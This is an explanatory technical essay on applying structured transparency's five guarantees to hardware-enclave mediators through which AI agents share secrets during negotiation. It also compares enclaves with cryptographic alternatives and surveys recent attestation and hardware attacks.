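# Applying structured transparency's five guarantees to enclave mediators between AI agents

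## The five guarantees, the mediator and the enclave

Structured transparency is the aim of enforcing set rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. When AI agents disclose secrets to each other through a program in a hardware enclave, the enclave provides input privacy under certain conditions and part of output verification, which are two of the framework's five guarantees. It does not by itself provide output privacy, input verification or flow governance.

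An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the company that runs the machine. Two AI agents acting for different people or firms can each send a secret to a program inside the enclave, which returns only the kind of result both sides accepted beforehand. Sealing off the program does not determine whether the secrets are true, how much the result reveals, or who may later replace the program. The five guarantees let us consider these questions separately.

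### Where the guarantees come from

Trask, Bluemke and three colleagues set out the framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They worked at the University of Oxford, its Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. They credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology. He used it again for a July 2024 essay in *AI Prospects* on security, privacy and international cooperation.

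Trask and colleagues argue that the trade-off between using sensitive data and protecting it is less stark than people usually describe. In the usual description, a hospital either shares its records and risks misuse, or locks them up and forgoes the research. They argue that some very old practices already avoid this choice. A secret ballot gives the public a true count without revealing how any individual voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without anyone opening it.

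Structured transparency draws on Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, the idea that people care less about restricting information than about ensuring that it flows in a way that suits the setting. Trask and colleagues leave open which flow suits a given setting. The five guarantees help to enforce whatever flow somebody has chosen, good or bad. For example, a company could train a model on encrypted records of its users' browsing, add statistical noise to protect each individual, and still use what it learned to manipulate those users.

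An information flow is the path information takes from the parties who supply it, through any processing, to the parties who receive a result. Trask and colleagues explain the five guarantees using the example of a letter, which goes from a writer, through the post, to a reader.

Input privacy means that others can process information without learning it. An envelope does this for a letter, since postal workers can sort and carry it without reading it. Output privacy means that those who receive the result cannot use it to infer inputs that the senders wanted to keep private. An envelope cannot provide this, so the writer has to leave out whatever the reader should not learn, along with anything that would let the reader infer it. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, a set of course notes, illustrates the difference with a letter to the postman's mother, who reads it aloud to him. Input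 privacy is intact, because the flow ended when he delivered the letter, and whatever he hears afterwards comes from the output.

Input verification lets a recipient check that the inputs came from a source they trust, or have some stated attribute such as a date. The signature on the letter does this. Output verification lets a party check attributes of the processing, as a wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. Trask and colleagues grant that the two kinds of verification are hard to tell apart when a flow involves little computation, as with the letter. The difference is clearer when a program calculates something, such as a price from two numbers. A signature can show who sent each number, but other evidence is needed to show which program calculated the price.

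Flow governance assures everyone with standing over the information that it will be used as agreed, and includes control over who can change the flow. Trask and colleagues picture the letter travelling in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* shows why this is a separate guarantee: if anyone can change the flow, the other four guarantees are at risk.

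Not every information flow needs all five guarantees. Trask and colleagues think that a scheme for studying household energy use could probably do without either kind of verification, because no party to it gains by corrupting the data or the computation. Agents that bargain with each other need both kinds, since each side benefits from a false input or a rigged calculation. Trask and colleagues also find a tension between privacy and verification, because a recipient who sees less has less to check, and this tension is sharper for bargaining agents.

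### Copying, bundling and oversight

Three problems make such flows hard to enforce by ordinary means. The copy problem is that a person who hands over information also hands over control of it. The recipient can keep it, use it or pass it on. A court may punish misuse later, but nothing technical prevents it.

The bundling problem is that sharing one fact often means sharing others with it. A customer who shows a barman a driver's licence to prove they are old enough to drink also reveals their name, address and date of birth. Cutting the date of birth out of the card would hide the other details, but the barman would have no reason to believe the date without them. OpenMined's notes pair the copying and bundling problems with the two privacy guarantees. Input privacy addresses copying, since nobody can copy an input they never see. Output privacy addresses bundling by separating what a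 person wants to share from what would otherwise come with it.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an edit problem. Whoever stores information may alter it before sending it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

The traditional remedy is a trusted intermediary, such as a lawyer hired by two firms. The lawyer can read both sets of papers, decide whether they are genuine, and pass on only the fact that matters. Neither firm gets a copy of the other's papers, so neither can misuse them. But the lawyer now knows more than either client and could sell the information or disclose it by accident. A supervisor who checks the lawyer's work properly has to see the same papers, and could misuse them too. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

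An enclave can replace the lawyer with a program that its operator cannot watch. Trusted people must still vouch for the program and the hardware, but they never have to see the secrets.

### What a mediator does, and why agents want one

A mediator is a program that receives private information from several agents and returns only an agreed result. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that sent it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Google and Google DeepMind, defines the task in standard cryptographic notation. Parties holding private data x₁ to xₙ want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), where F is a function they have agreed on. The answer must be correct, and no party may learn anything about another's data beyond what y implies.

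Their first example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing how much either has. The two agree in advance on a language model, a prompt, a constraint on the inputs (two 32-bit whole numbers) and a constraint on the output (only the word "first" or "second"). Comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model, but Shumailov and colleagues use this simple case to show the procedure, which they want to apply to tasks too loosely defined for cryptographic methods to be practical.

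In a simple negotiation, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each hold a secret reservation price between 1 and 128, the worst price their principal would accept. The buyer will pay at most 96, and the seller will take no less than 64. Both agents send their numbers to a mediator, which sets the price at the midpoint if the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's and otherwise declares no deal. Here the price is (96 + 64) / 2 = 80. The trade creates 32 units of gain, the difference between the two reservation prices, and each side gets 16.

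Without a mediator, whichever agent reveals its limit first loses most of that gain. If the seller's agent reveals the 64, the buyer's agent can offer 65 and keep 31 of the 32 units. If the buyer's agent reveals the 96, the seller's agent can hold out for 95. So both agents bluff, and if they bluff hard enough, they will walk away from a trade that would have benefited both.

The difficulty is worse when the secret is the thing for sale. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who must describe an idea before an investor will pay for it. If what the inventor discloses is worth ω̂ and the price is P, an investor who pays ends up with ω̂ − P, while one who takes the idea without paying keeps the full ω̂. The inventor foresees this and discloses nothing, so the investor doesn't invest. Economists call this the disclosure paradox, after work by Kenneth Arrow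 and Richard Nelson.

Stephenson and colleagues move the bargaining into an enclave. The investor gives an agent a capped budget. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either withdraws, or time runs out, it deletes the session. The investor can no longer take the idea without paying, so the inventor can safely disclose everything, provided, as Stephenson and colleagues note, that the enclave stays secure and the agents can judge what the invention is worth. They also consider agents that make mistakes about payment, and find that the budget cap and the inventor's agent's right to refuse together preserve most of the benefit.

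The bargaining solution gives the same price as the midpoint rule. If the seller could realise a fraction α₀ of the value on its own, the seller's share of the whole is θ = (1 + α₀) / 2. For a good worth 96 to the buyer and 64 to the seller, α₀ is 2/3, θ is 5/6, and the price is 5/6 of 96, or 80.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, describe an enclave program of a few lines that runs the negotiation, returns the contract to the principals if there is a deal, and returns nothing if there is none. They compare this with agents negotiating on an ordinary server that keeps logs, where the principals can read every message afterwards, including ideas and bids, whatever the outcome. A human go-between cannot match the enclave when talks fail, because people cannot erase what they have heard.

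Game theorists use the word "mediator" more broadly. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz use it for any entity that shapes the rules of a game to steer self-interested players, whether by restricting their options, paying them, recommending moves or controlling what they know. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a test of one such mediator in CoopEval, a benchmark in which six language models played games that tempt each player to exploit the others. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome, the models averaged 0.072 with no mechanism and 0.695 when they could delegate their moves to a mediator. That mediator picks actions for whoever delegates and handles no confidential information. The result suggests that current models can make good use of a third party, but it doesn't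 show whether they would share confidential information with one.

### How an enclave works

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes an enclave through three properties. The first is isolation, meaning that software outside the enclave cannot read or write the program inside and can reach it only through defined interfaces. The second is protected memory, which the hardware encrypts and checks for tampering, so an operator who inspects it finds only ciphertext. The third is remote attestation, which lets a remote party check what is running before sending it anything.

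Language models were long hard to run in enclaves because they use graphics processors and the protection covered only the main processor. Current hardware covers both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with the protection on and off on the same machine. It combined Intel's enclave technology, TDX, with NVIDIA's confidential mode, which also encrypts the links between the chips. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% on a well-configured system and by 30 to 40% on standard software with the wrong settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, though they note that NVIDIA reports a similarly small loss. They measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure. With a loss of 1 to 3%, a mediator that has to read contracts or weigh an argument is as practical as one that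 averages two numbers.

Attestation carries most of the weight when strangers deal through a machine that neither controls. The enclave hardware produces a short signed statement:

`σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)`

Hash(code) is the measurement, a fixed-length fingerprint of the program that the enclave loaded. Changing a single character of the program gives a different fingerprint. The nonce is a random number that the verifier generates for this one request. Sign produces the attestation, σ, which is a digital signature made with a secret key that the hardware protects and the host is not meant to extract. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used to sign exactly this fingerprint and nonce.

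In the price negotiation, the buyer's side would go through it in this order:

1. Before the negotiation, the buyer's principal reads the mediator's source code, or has an expert read it, and computes the fingerprint of the version that applies the midpoint rule.
2. The buyer's agent sends the enclave a fresh nonce and receives σ in return.
3. The agent checks σ, and only then sends the number 96.

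The check in the last step has three parts, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lays out. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, which prevents an ordinary computer from being passed off as an enclave. The measurement must match the fingerprint that the principal approved, which rules out an altered program, such as one that forwards both numbers to the seller. The nonce must be the one just sent, or the host could replay an old attestation from when the approved program was running.

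These steps supply the part of output verification that comes with the hardware, which is evidence of which program is running. They don't show whether the program is any good, and a carelessly written mediator still gets a valid signature. Isolation and protected memory supply input privacy, so the host cannot read the 96 or the 64, and neither agent sees the other's number as it enters the enclave. This holds only if the program leaks nothing and the hardware withstands attack, which it has not always done. Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, so the manufacturer becomes the last overseer in the chain.

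The enclave hardware does not secure the other three guarantees. In the example, output privacy fails when the mediator announces a price of 80, because a buyer who knows the rule and its own input of 96 can work out the seller's 64. Duddu and He make the same point about language models, which can repeat a secret input in their answers however well the enclave protects the memory. The enclave also does not verify that inputs are true. If the buyer's agent enters 70 instead of 96, a mediator that runs correctly in a perfect enclave will set a price of 67, and the buyer will save 13 units. Flow governance is also incomplete, because a measurement identifies one version of the program but does not determine who may approve the next version or how often the agents may run the current one.

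## Specifying who may learn what, and choosing the technology

An enclave protects whatever program its builders load into it, even one that reveals too much. The builders therefore need to write down the information flow they want before they choose hardware or write code. An auditor will need the same document later, because they can't tell whether a mediator leaks without knowing what its builders meant each party to learn.

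### Listing the parties and the outcomes

In the price negotiation, the buyer, the seller and their agents could learn something, and so could the host, the developer who wrote the mediator, the supplier of any language model it uses, and outsiders with a stake in the deal, such as a co-owner of the goods or a tax authority. The builders should state what each of them may learn after a deal, after no deal, and after a breakdown, such as a crash before the mediator has produced a result. A mediator that keeps information private when talks succeed can still leak it when they fail, for example if a crash report contains both reservation prices.

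The table fills this in for the midpoint rule. In the example with a deal, the buyer's limit is 96 and the seller's is 64, as before. In the example with no deal, the seller's limit is 110.

| Party | After a deal at 80 | After no deal | After a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | The price, which together with its own 96 implies the seller's 64 | That the seller's limit is above 96 | Only that the session failed |
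| Buyer's principal | Everything its agent learns | Everything its agent learns | Everything its agent learns |
| Seller's agent | The price, which together with its own 64 implies the buyer's 96 | That the buyer's limit is below 110 | Only that the session failed |
| Seller's principal | Everything its agent learns | Everything its agent learns | Everything its agent learns |
| Host | That a session took place, and when | The same, with nothing to distinguish it from a deal | That the session failed |
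| Developer | Nothing | Nothing | An error code that does not depend on either limit |
| Model supplier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outsiders | The price, if a law or contract entitles them to it | Nothing | Nothing |

After a deal, each side can use the rule to work out the other's limit (the buyer computes 2 × 80 − 96 = 64). Principals who find this unacceptable have to agree on a different rule, because better hardware won't prevent it.

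The agents in this example run outside the mediator and report back, so each principal learns everything its agent learns. If the agents run inside the enclave, an agent can examine a secret that its principal never sees, so their entries can differ. If the buyer's firm owns the machine, the entries for the buyer and the host merge, and the firm learns everything that either may learn. The builders should check that this combination is acceptable too.

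The builders could send the same message for a breakdown as for no deal. The agents would then learn less from a failed negotiation, but they wouldn't know whether it was worth trying again.

Rules are harder to write for a result that depends on several people's secrets. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a default rule that only someone entitled to see every input may see the result. In its example, Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She sends a query that returns her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but which one she gets reveals whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Under the default rule, software outside the agents' control encrypts the answer so that Alice cannot read it, because it depends on Charlie's salary.

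This default is too strict for the price negotiation. Only the buyer's side may see the 96 and only the seller's side may see the 64, so nobody could read a price calculated from both. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for approved functions, each with its own rule about who may see the result. The midpoint rule would need such an exception, and somebody would have to judge whether the price reveals too much.

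In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of them, and the system preserved privacy in all of them. The privacy result depends on people labelling each item of data correctly, because the encryption follows the labels regardless of what the agents decide.

### A perfectly trusted third party as the yardstick

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary third party that everyone trusts completely. Each participant i privately sends this third party an input xᵢ. The third party computes y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) without error, sends back y, and reveals nothing else.

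Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, a survey of his own textbook, explains how the comparison works. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that an attacker could not also achieve against the imaginary third party. More exactly, for every efficient attacker A on the real protocol, there must be an efficient attacker A′ in the ideal setting who controls the same parties. For any inputs x, no efficient test may be able to tell these two outcomes apart:

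`REAL(A, x)` and `IDEAL(A′, x)`

Goldreich's (2004) textbook chapter *General Cryptographic Protocols* finds that, under various conditions, people can build a secure protocol for any function they want to compute together.

The ideal is less protective than it sounds. With two parties, it runs as follows:

1. Each party sends its input. A dishonest party may send a false input or none at all, in which case the third party can use a default value.
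2. The third party computes the results and sends the first party its result.
3. If the first party is dishonest, it may now tell the third party to stop.
4. Otherwise, the second party receives its result.

Goldreich does not count a false input or an early stop as a security breach in this setting. A mediator could therefore match the ideal and still disappoint both principals, and each remaining gap needs its own guarantee.

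The third party cannot tell whether an input is true, so input verification has to deal with false ones. The ideal does rule out a worse kind of manipulation, because the buyer's agent must choose its number before it learns anything about the seller's. It can enter 65 as a guess, but not in response to seeing 64.

The third party also does not hide what y implies. A dishonest party may use everything it knows, including its own input and the result, which is how the buyer gets from 80 to 64. Output privacy is meant to limit this.

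Refusing to take part and leaving early both fall under flow governance. With only two parties, no protocol can in general stop one of them from leaving as soon as it has its result, even if they only want to agree on a random number. An enclave does not remove this problem, because its host carries its messages. A host working with the buyer could deliver the buyer's copy of the price and drop the seller's. The principals should agree in advance on whether a price binds a seller who never received it, and on what happens to secrets already submitted when somebody withdraws. No technical guarantee can force a party to take part, so the arrangement has to leave each side better off than it would be if it stayed away.

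Input privacy brings the real mediator closer to the ideal by hiding the inputs from the host, and output verification does so by giving the parties evidence of which program is running. However, Goldreich points out that it is impossible in general to hide all information about the length of the inputs. This hardly matters for numbers between 1 and 128, but agents that submit documents should pad them to a standard length.

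### NDAI agreements as a worked specification

The NDAI agreements of Stephenson and colleagues show what a fuller specification looks like. They address the disclosure paradox, an example of what economists call a hold-up problem. The full protocol has five steps:

1. The seller learns the value of its invention, ω. The buyer does not know it.
2. Each side decides whether to delegate to an agent in the enclave. If either refuses, both are back where they started, with no disclosure and no sale.
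3. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent as much of the invention as it is willing to entrust to the hardware.
4. The agents bargain inside the enclave, where the buyer's agent can inspect the invention. The buyer's agent offers a price within its budget or exits. The seller's agent checks whether the price matches the bargaining split, then accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the enclave completes the exchange. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, it deletes the session.

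The agents and their principals have different entries in the table. The buyer's agent sees the whole invention in every session that reaches the fourth step, but the buyer sees it only after a deal. A session that runs out of time has the same consequence as one that ends without a deal, so the buyer gains nothing by stalling. If the buyer's agent leaves early, the seller isn't harmed, because the agent takes nothing with it.

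Stephenson and colleagues derive the seller's share from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics that splits the gains from a deal according to what each side would have without one. Without a deal, the seller has aω, where a is the fraction of the value it could realise alone (earlier written α₀), and the buyer has nothing. The rule picks the payoffs u_S for the seller and u_B for the buyer that maximise

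`(u_S − aω) × u_B, where u_S + u_B = ω`

For a fixed total, a product of two amounts is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains the same amount, and the seller ends up with

`u_S = aω + (ω − aω) / 2 = ω(1 + a) / 2`

If a is 0.4 and the invention is worth 100, the seller could earn 40 without the buyer. A deal creates another 60, which the two sides split equally. The buyer pays 70 and keeps 30, so the seller receives 70% of the value, or (1 + 0.4) / 2.

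This result assumes that the hardware keeps the secret secure and that the agents faithfully pursue their principals' interests. Neither assumption holds perfectly in practice, so Stephenson and colleagues limit the value of any secret the hardware may hold. They also contain the agents' errors by using the budget cap and having the seller's agent refuse any offer below its share.

The paper's equations are less favorable than its conclusion that these safeguards preserve most of the gains. The equations assume inventions worth between 0 and 1, and a buyer's agent whose offers miss the right price by a random amount, up to some maximum error in either direction. When the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer breaks even at a maximum error of 0.4 without a cap and 0.6 with one. With a = 0.4, the seller's share is 0.7, and the break-even points are 0.30 without a cap and about 0.36 with one. The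 cap still helps, but only a little, because the buyer had less to gain.

The rejection rule also makes half of the deals fail, however small the errors are, because half of the random errors are negative and every negative error puts the offer below the seller's share. Stephenson and colleagues consider having the buyer's agent add a fixed amount to every offer. In the case they work out, which has very large errors, this benefits the buyer only if the seller's share is below one half. Under their bargaining rule, the share is always above one half when the seller can earn anything alone. A seller's agent that accepted slightly low offers would save many of these deals, though the buyer's agent might then make low offers on purpose.

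The model also assumes that errors are unrelated to how complicated the invention is, and the paper acknowledges that the predictions would need to be re-examined if harder inventions led to larger errors. Experiments are needed to test whether real language models behave as faithfully as this model requires.

### Computing without an enclave

For two numbers, the principals don't need an enclave. Secure multi-party computation lets several machines calculate a result together without exposing the inputs to any of them. Suppose two separate companies each run a server, and every sum keeps only its last three digits. To split the buyer's number, 96, the buyer's agent picks a random number, 731, and sends it to the first server. The agent then sends 365 to the second server, because 731 + 365 = 1,096, which becomes 96. The seller's agent splits its 64 into 208 and 856 in the same way.

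The first server adds its two numbers and gets 939. The second gets 1,221, which becomes 221. The two totals add up to 1,160, which becomes 160, and half of that is the price of 80. Neither server could learn either limit from the numbers it received, as long as the two companies don't share those numbers with each other.

The servers also have to check that the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's before they reveal the price. They cannot do this separately, so they must exchange messages. One comparison takes little work, but a language model needs vast numbers of such steps. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, explain that cryptography reverses which parts of running a model take the most work. The large matrix multiplications that dominate ordinary computation become comparatively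 easy, while small non-linear operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, require the most work.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages that multi-party computation needs by letting a machine calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the basic version that Duddu and He describe, one party encrypts its input, another evaluates the function on the encrypted data, and only the first party can decrypt the result. Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation requires less computation but more network traffic.

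These methods remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but they often require other kinds of trust. Most cryptographic systems for running language models assume that participants are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets. The faster systems often add helpers that must not collude. Two companies bargaining over a price have a reason to cheat, so semi-honest security is a poor fit. Protecting against participants who break the rules requires considerably more computation.

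A seller could instead reveal only selected facts, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that an invention has some property without showing the invention. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with this approach. First, the buyer has to know which questions to ask, and an agent that inspects the whole invention has a better idea of what they are. A buyer that learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may think it is buying a forklift and end up with an elephant. Second, the proven fact can itself be valuable. During the Manhattan Project, confirmation that a controlled chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without the details.

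The remaining option without an enclave is to run a language model on an ordinary server. This costs nothing extra, and the model can read contracts or weigh arguments. But whoever runs the server can read everything, and the agents have no evidence of which model or instructions produced the answer. This option is reasonable only for secrets that both sides would entrust to the operator anyway.

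### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as the trusted third party, under constraints that prevent it from passing on what it reads. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. In one of their examples, research groups want to know whether they are working on the same question. Each group submits a list of its projects, and a model compares the lists and may output only yes or no. Standard multi-party computation is badly suited to this because nobody can write an exact formula in advance for when two research ideas compete.

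Such an environment has three requirements:

- **Statelessness.** The model must keep nothing from one session to the next, so that private data can't leak later and earlier dealings can't influence the answer.
- **Explicit information flow control.** The parties agree on what may go in and come out, the system cannot depart from this, and users can verify that it runs the agreed model, prompt and constraints.
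- **A trustworthy and capable model.** The model must be able to do the task well enough for the people relying on it, and behave as they expect.

Statelessness and flow control overlap with the five guarantees, but capability does not. The imaginary third party computes F without error, and the structured transparency framework assumes that the computation is worth protecting. But a language model can give a wrong answer even when its computation is private and verified.

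Shumailov and colleagues tested this weakness on graph colouring, in which no two connected points may have the same colour. They generated a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to check proposed three-colour solutions. Its accuracy was 35%. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to what a mediator could do today. The model also wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself, which is a more lasting observation. In the price negotiation, a model could likewise read the contract terms while an ordinary program applies the midpoint rule.

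Such an environment also offers weaker privacy in principle than cryptography, whose proofs rest on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic, and that this is partly unavoidable because a request in ordinary language may not correspond to any precise function F that a proof could refer to.

An enclave is the most practical way to build a mediator today, though Shumailov and colleagues think dedicated hardware might eventually leave users with fewer components to trust. In 2025 they judged that all three requirements could be only partly met. Graphics processors had no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, so operators might have to switch them off and on between sessions. Full attestation also required open model weights and code, which excludes most of the strongest commercial models. Duddu and He have since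 built and tested a version in an enclave, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### What cryptography and enclaves cost

The difference in overhead determines which technology to use for most mediators that need a language model. Duddu and He compare the following figures. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Method | Model | Reported cost |
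|---|---|---|
| PUMA, multi-party computation among three parties | LLaMA-7B, 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee, computation between two parties | LLaMA-7B | About 8 minutes per token on ordinary processors |
| THOR, homomorphic encryption | BERT-base, a much smaller model | About 10 minutes to process 128 tokens on a graphics processor |
| Enclave | Language models generally | Less than 7% more than without an enclave |

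At five minutes per token, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, points out that PUMA's figure also assumes three semi-honest parties. Network traffic can be just as prohibitive, reaching about 285 gigabytes for Iron, an early two-party system.

The cryptographic figures don't show which method is best. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. Some systems left out preparation time, assumed very fast networks or used simplified models. But no plausible correction for these differences would bring the overhead near that of an enclave. The largest model that anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. For a model of about 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues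 project minutes to hours per token, plus terabytes of communication for setup.

Progress has continued in fairly small steps. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs two-server computation on BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of its kind, but still assumes two semi-honest servers that do not collude. An earlier survey cited by Das and colleagues estimates that one family of homomorphic encryption is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. Closing that gap would take 23 successive speedups of 1.5 times.

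A mediator that only compares or averages numbers can use multi-party computation, which means its principals don't have to trust a chip manufacturer. If the mediator has to read documents or judge an invention, an enclave is the only one of these options that runs at a tolerable speed while keeping the secrets from the host.

Such a mediator also needs steps that the 7% does not cover. In the system that Duddu and He built, a model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a private document. A second model then took 8.6 seconds to check the answer for protected information, and rewriting an answer that failed the check took another 29.4 seconds. Even an answer that passed therefore took about four to six times as long as it would have in the enclave without the check.

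## Input privacy: keeping secrets from the host and the other agent

Once the principals have chosen an enclave, the buyer's agent has to get its limit of 96 to the mediator without the host or the seller's agent learning it. The host is harder to keep out because it owns the machine, starts the program and carries every message. The agent also cannot take back a number it has sent to the wrong place.

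### From attestation to erasure

The agent and the mediator go through five steps, and each one protects against somebody different.

1. The agent obtains an attestation. This protects against a host that runs the mediator on an ordinary computer.
2. The agent compares the measurement with the approved fingerprint. This protects against the seller's side as well as the host, since either might substitute another program.
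3. The agent binds its encrypted channel to the enclave it has just checked. This protects against anyone on the path between them, including the host's own networking software.
4. The agent releases the secret, and nothing beyond what the specification calls for. Encryption keeps the number from the host, and the program keeps it from the seller's agent.
5. The mediator erases both inputs and the keys for the session. This protects against people who gain access later, such as an intruder, the next user of the machine, or an official with a court order.

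The third step needs more than the attestation described so far, which covers only the program and the nonce. A host could pass the agent's nonce to a genuine enclave, hand back the genuine attestation, and receive the 96 on a connection that ends in its own software. To prevent this, the enclave generates a pair of keys after it starts, and the hardware signs a hash of the public one, pk, along with the rest:

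`σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce, Hash(pk))`

The agent then encrypts its number so that only the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it. If the host substitutes its own key, the hash no longer matches.

Nobody outside the enclave can watch it delete a secret. Stephenson and colleagues describe an invention as "provably deleted" when talks fail, but the proof is indirect. Attestation shows that the enclave loaded a program with an instruction to delete, but a principal has to read the program to know whether the instruction covers every copy, including any in logs, crash reports and the model's working memory. The host may also have recorded the encrypted traffic, which it could read if it ever obtained the key. The enclave should therefore create new keys for each session and destroy them at the end.

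Graphics processors make erasure less certain. Asad and Grunseid found that a processor could remain in an indeterminate state after a protected run, so they restarted the system each time to get accurate timings. They did not look for leftover secrets, but a mediator that handles one negotiation after another has reason to restart between them in case any remain.

### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

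The third step is weaker than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection, and none stopped a relay attack, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one.

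An attestation measurement identifies the software being run, but not which server is running it or where. Suppose the buyer's agent wants to reach a mediator in a guarded data centre, and someone who controls part of the network diverts the connection to a compromised machine elsewhere. If the agent receives acceptable evidence about the software, it has no grounds to refuse the connection. Adding the public key pk to the signature stops a host from simply swapping in its own key, but the agent still cannot tell whose machine it has reached.

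The finding affects systems already in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One of the resulting vulnerability entries, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for internet protocols, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections. This should catch errors in the protocol's design, though it cannot make the hardware manufacturer trustworthy.

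In the meantime, the principals can reduce the risk by specifying which machines are acceptable as well as which program. Each AMD server processor has an identifier, which a verifier uses to fetch the certificate for checking its attestations. Two principals could agree on a list of identifiers for machines whose location and owner they know. An attacker would then have to compromise one of those machines instead of whichever machine anywhere is easiest to compromise.

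### Five attacks on the hardware

All five steps assume that the hardware works as its manufacturer promises. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least five attacks that break this assumption.

Two of the attacks require physical access to the machine. Both use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. In TEE.fail, the attacker observes memory traffic with an interposer that costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). *DDRop* describes a smaller one, with about $159 of parts, that makes a server's memory silently discard updates (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026).

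The other three attacks work through software and require the attacker to control the host already. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret that an AMD processor uses to derive its attestation keys. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, defeats the protections that AMD's enclaves set up when a server starts. *SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data that an enclave leaves in the processor.

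In the table, SEV-SNP is AMD's enclave technology, while SGX and TDX are Intel's, and SGX is the older of the two. Both SEV-SNP and TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one under the control of software called a hypervisor. The BIOS is the firmware that starts the real machine.

| Attack | Access an attacker needs | Products | Property lost | Manufacturer's response |
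|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, plus control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Secrecy of memory, including some attestation keys | AMD plans no fix, and Intel considers such attacks out of scope |
| Key extraction on EPYC Milan, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP | Secrecy of the root of the chip's attestation keys | AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued a security brief |
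| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief physical visit, plus control of the host's software | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Assurance that memory is up to date; on TDX, also secrecy of memory and reliable attestation | Intel and AMD had advance notice; both had placed interposers out of scope in 2025 |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus an attached device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP, shown on an EPYC 9135; two earlier generations may be vulnerable | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and reliable attestation | AMD lists firmware dated 12 August and planned a further update for December |
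| SKYFALL, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC processors | Secrecy of data inside the processor | AMD lists microcode dated 12 August and planned a further update for November |

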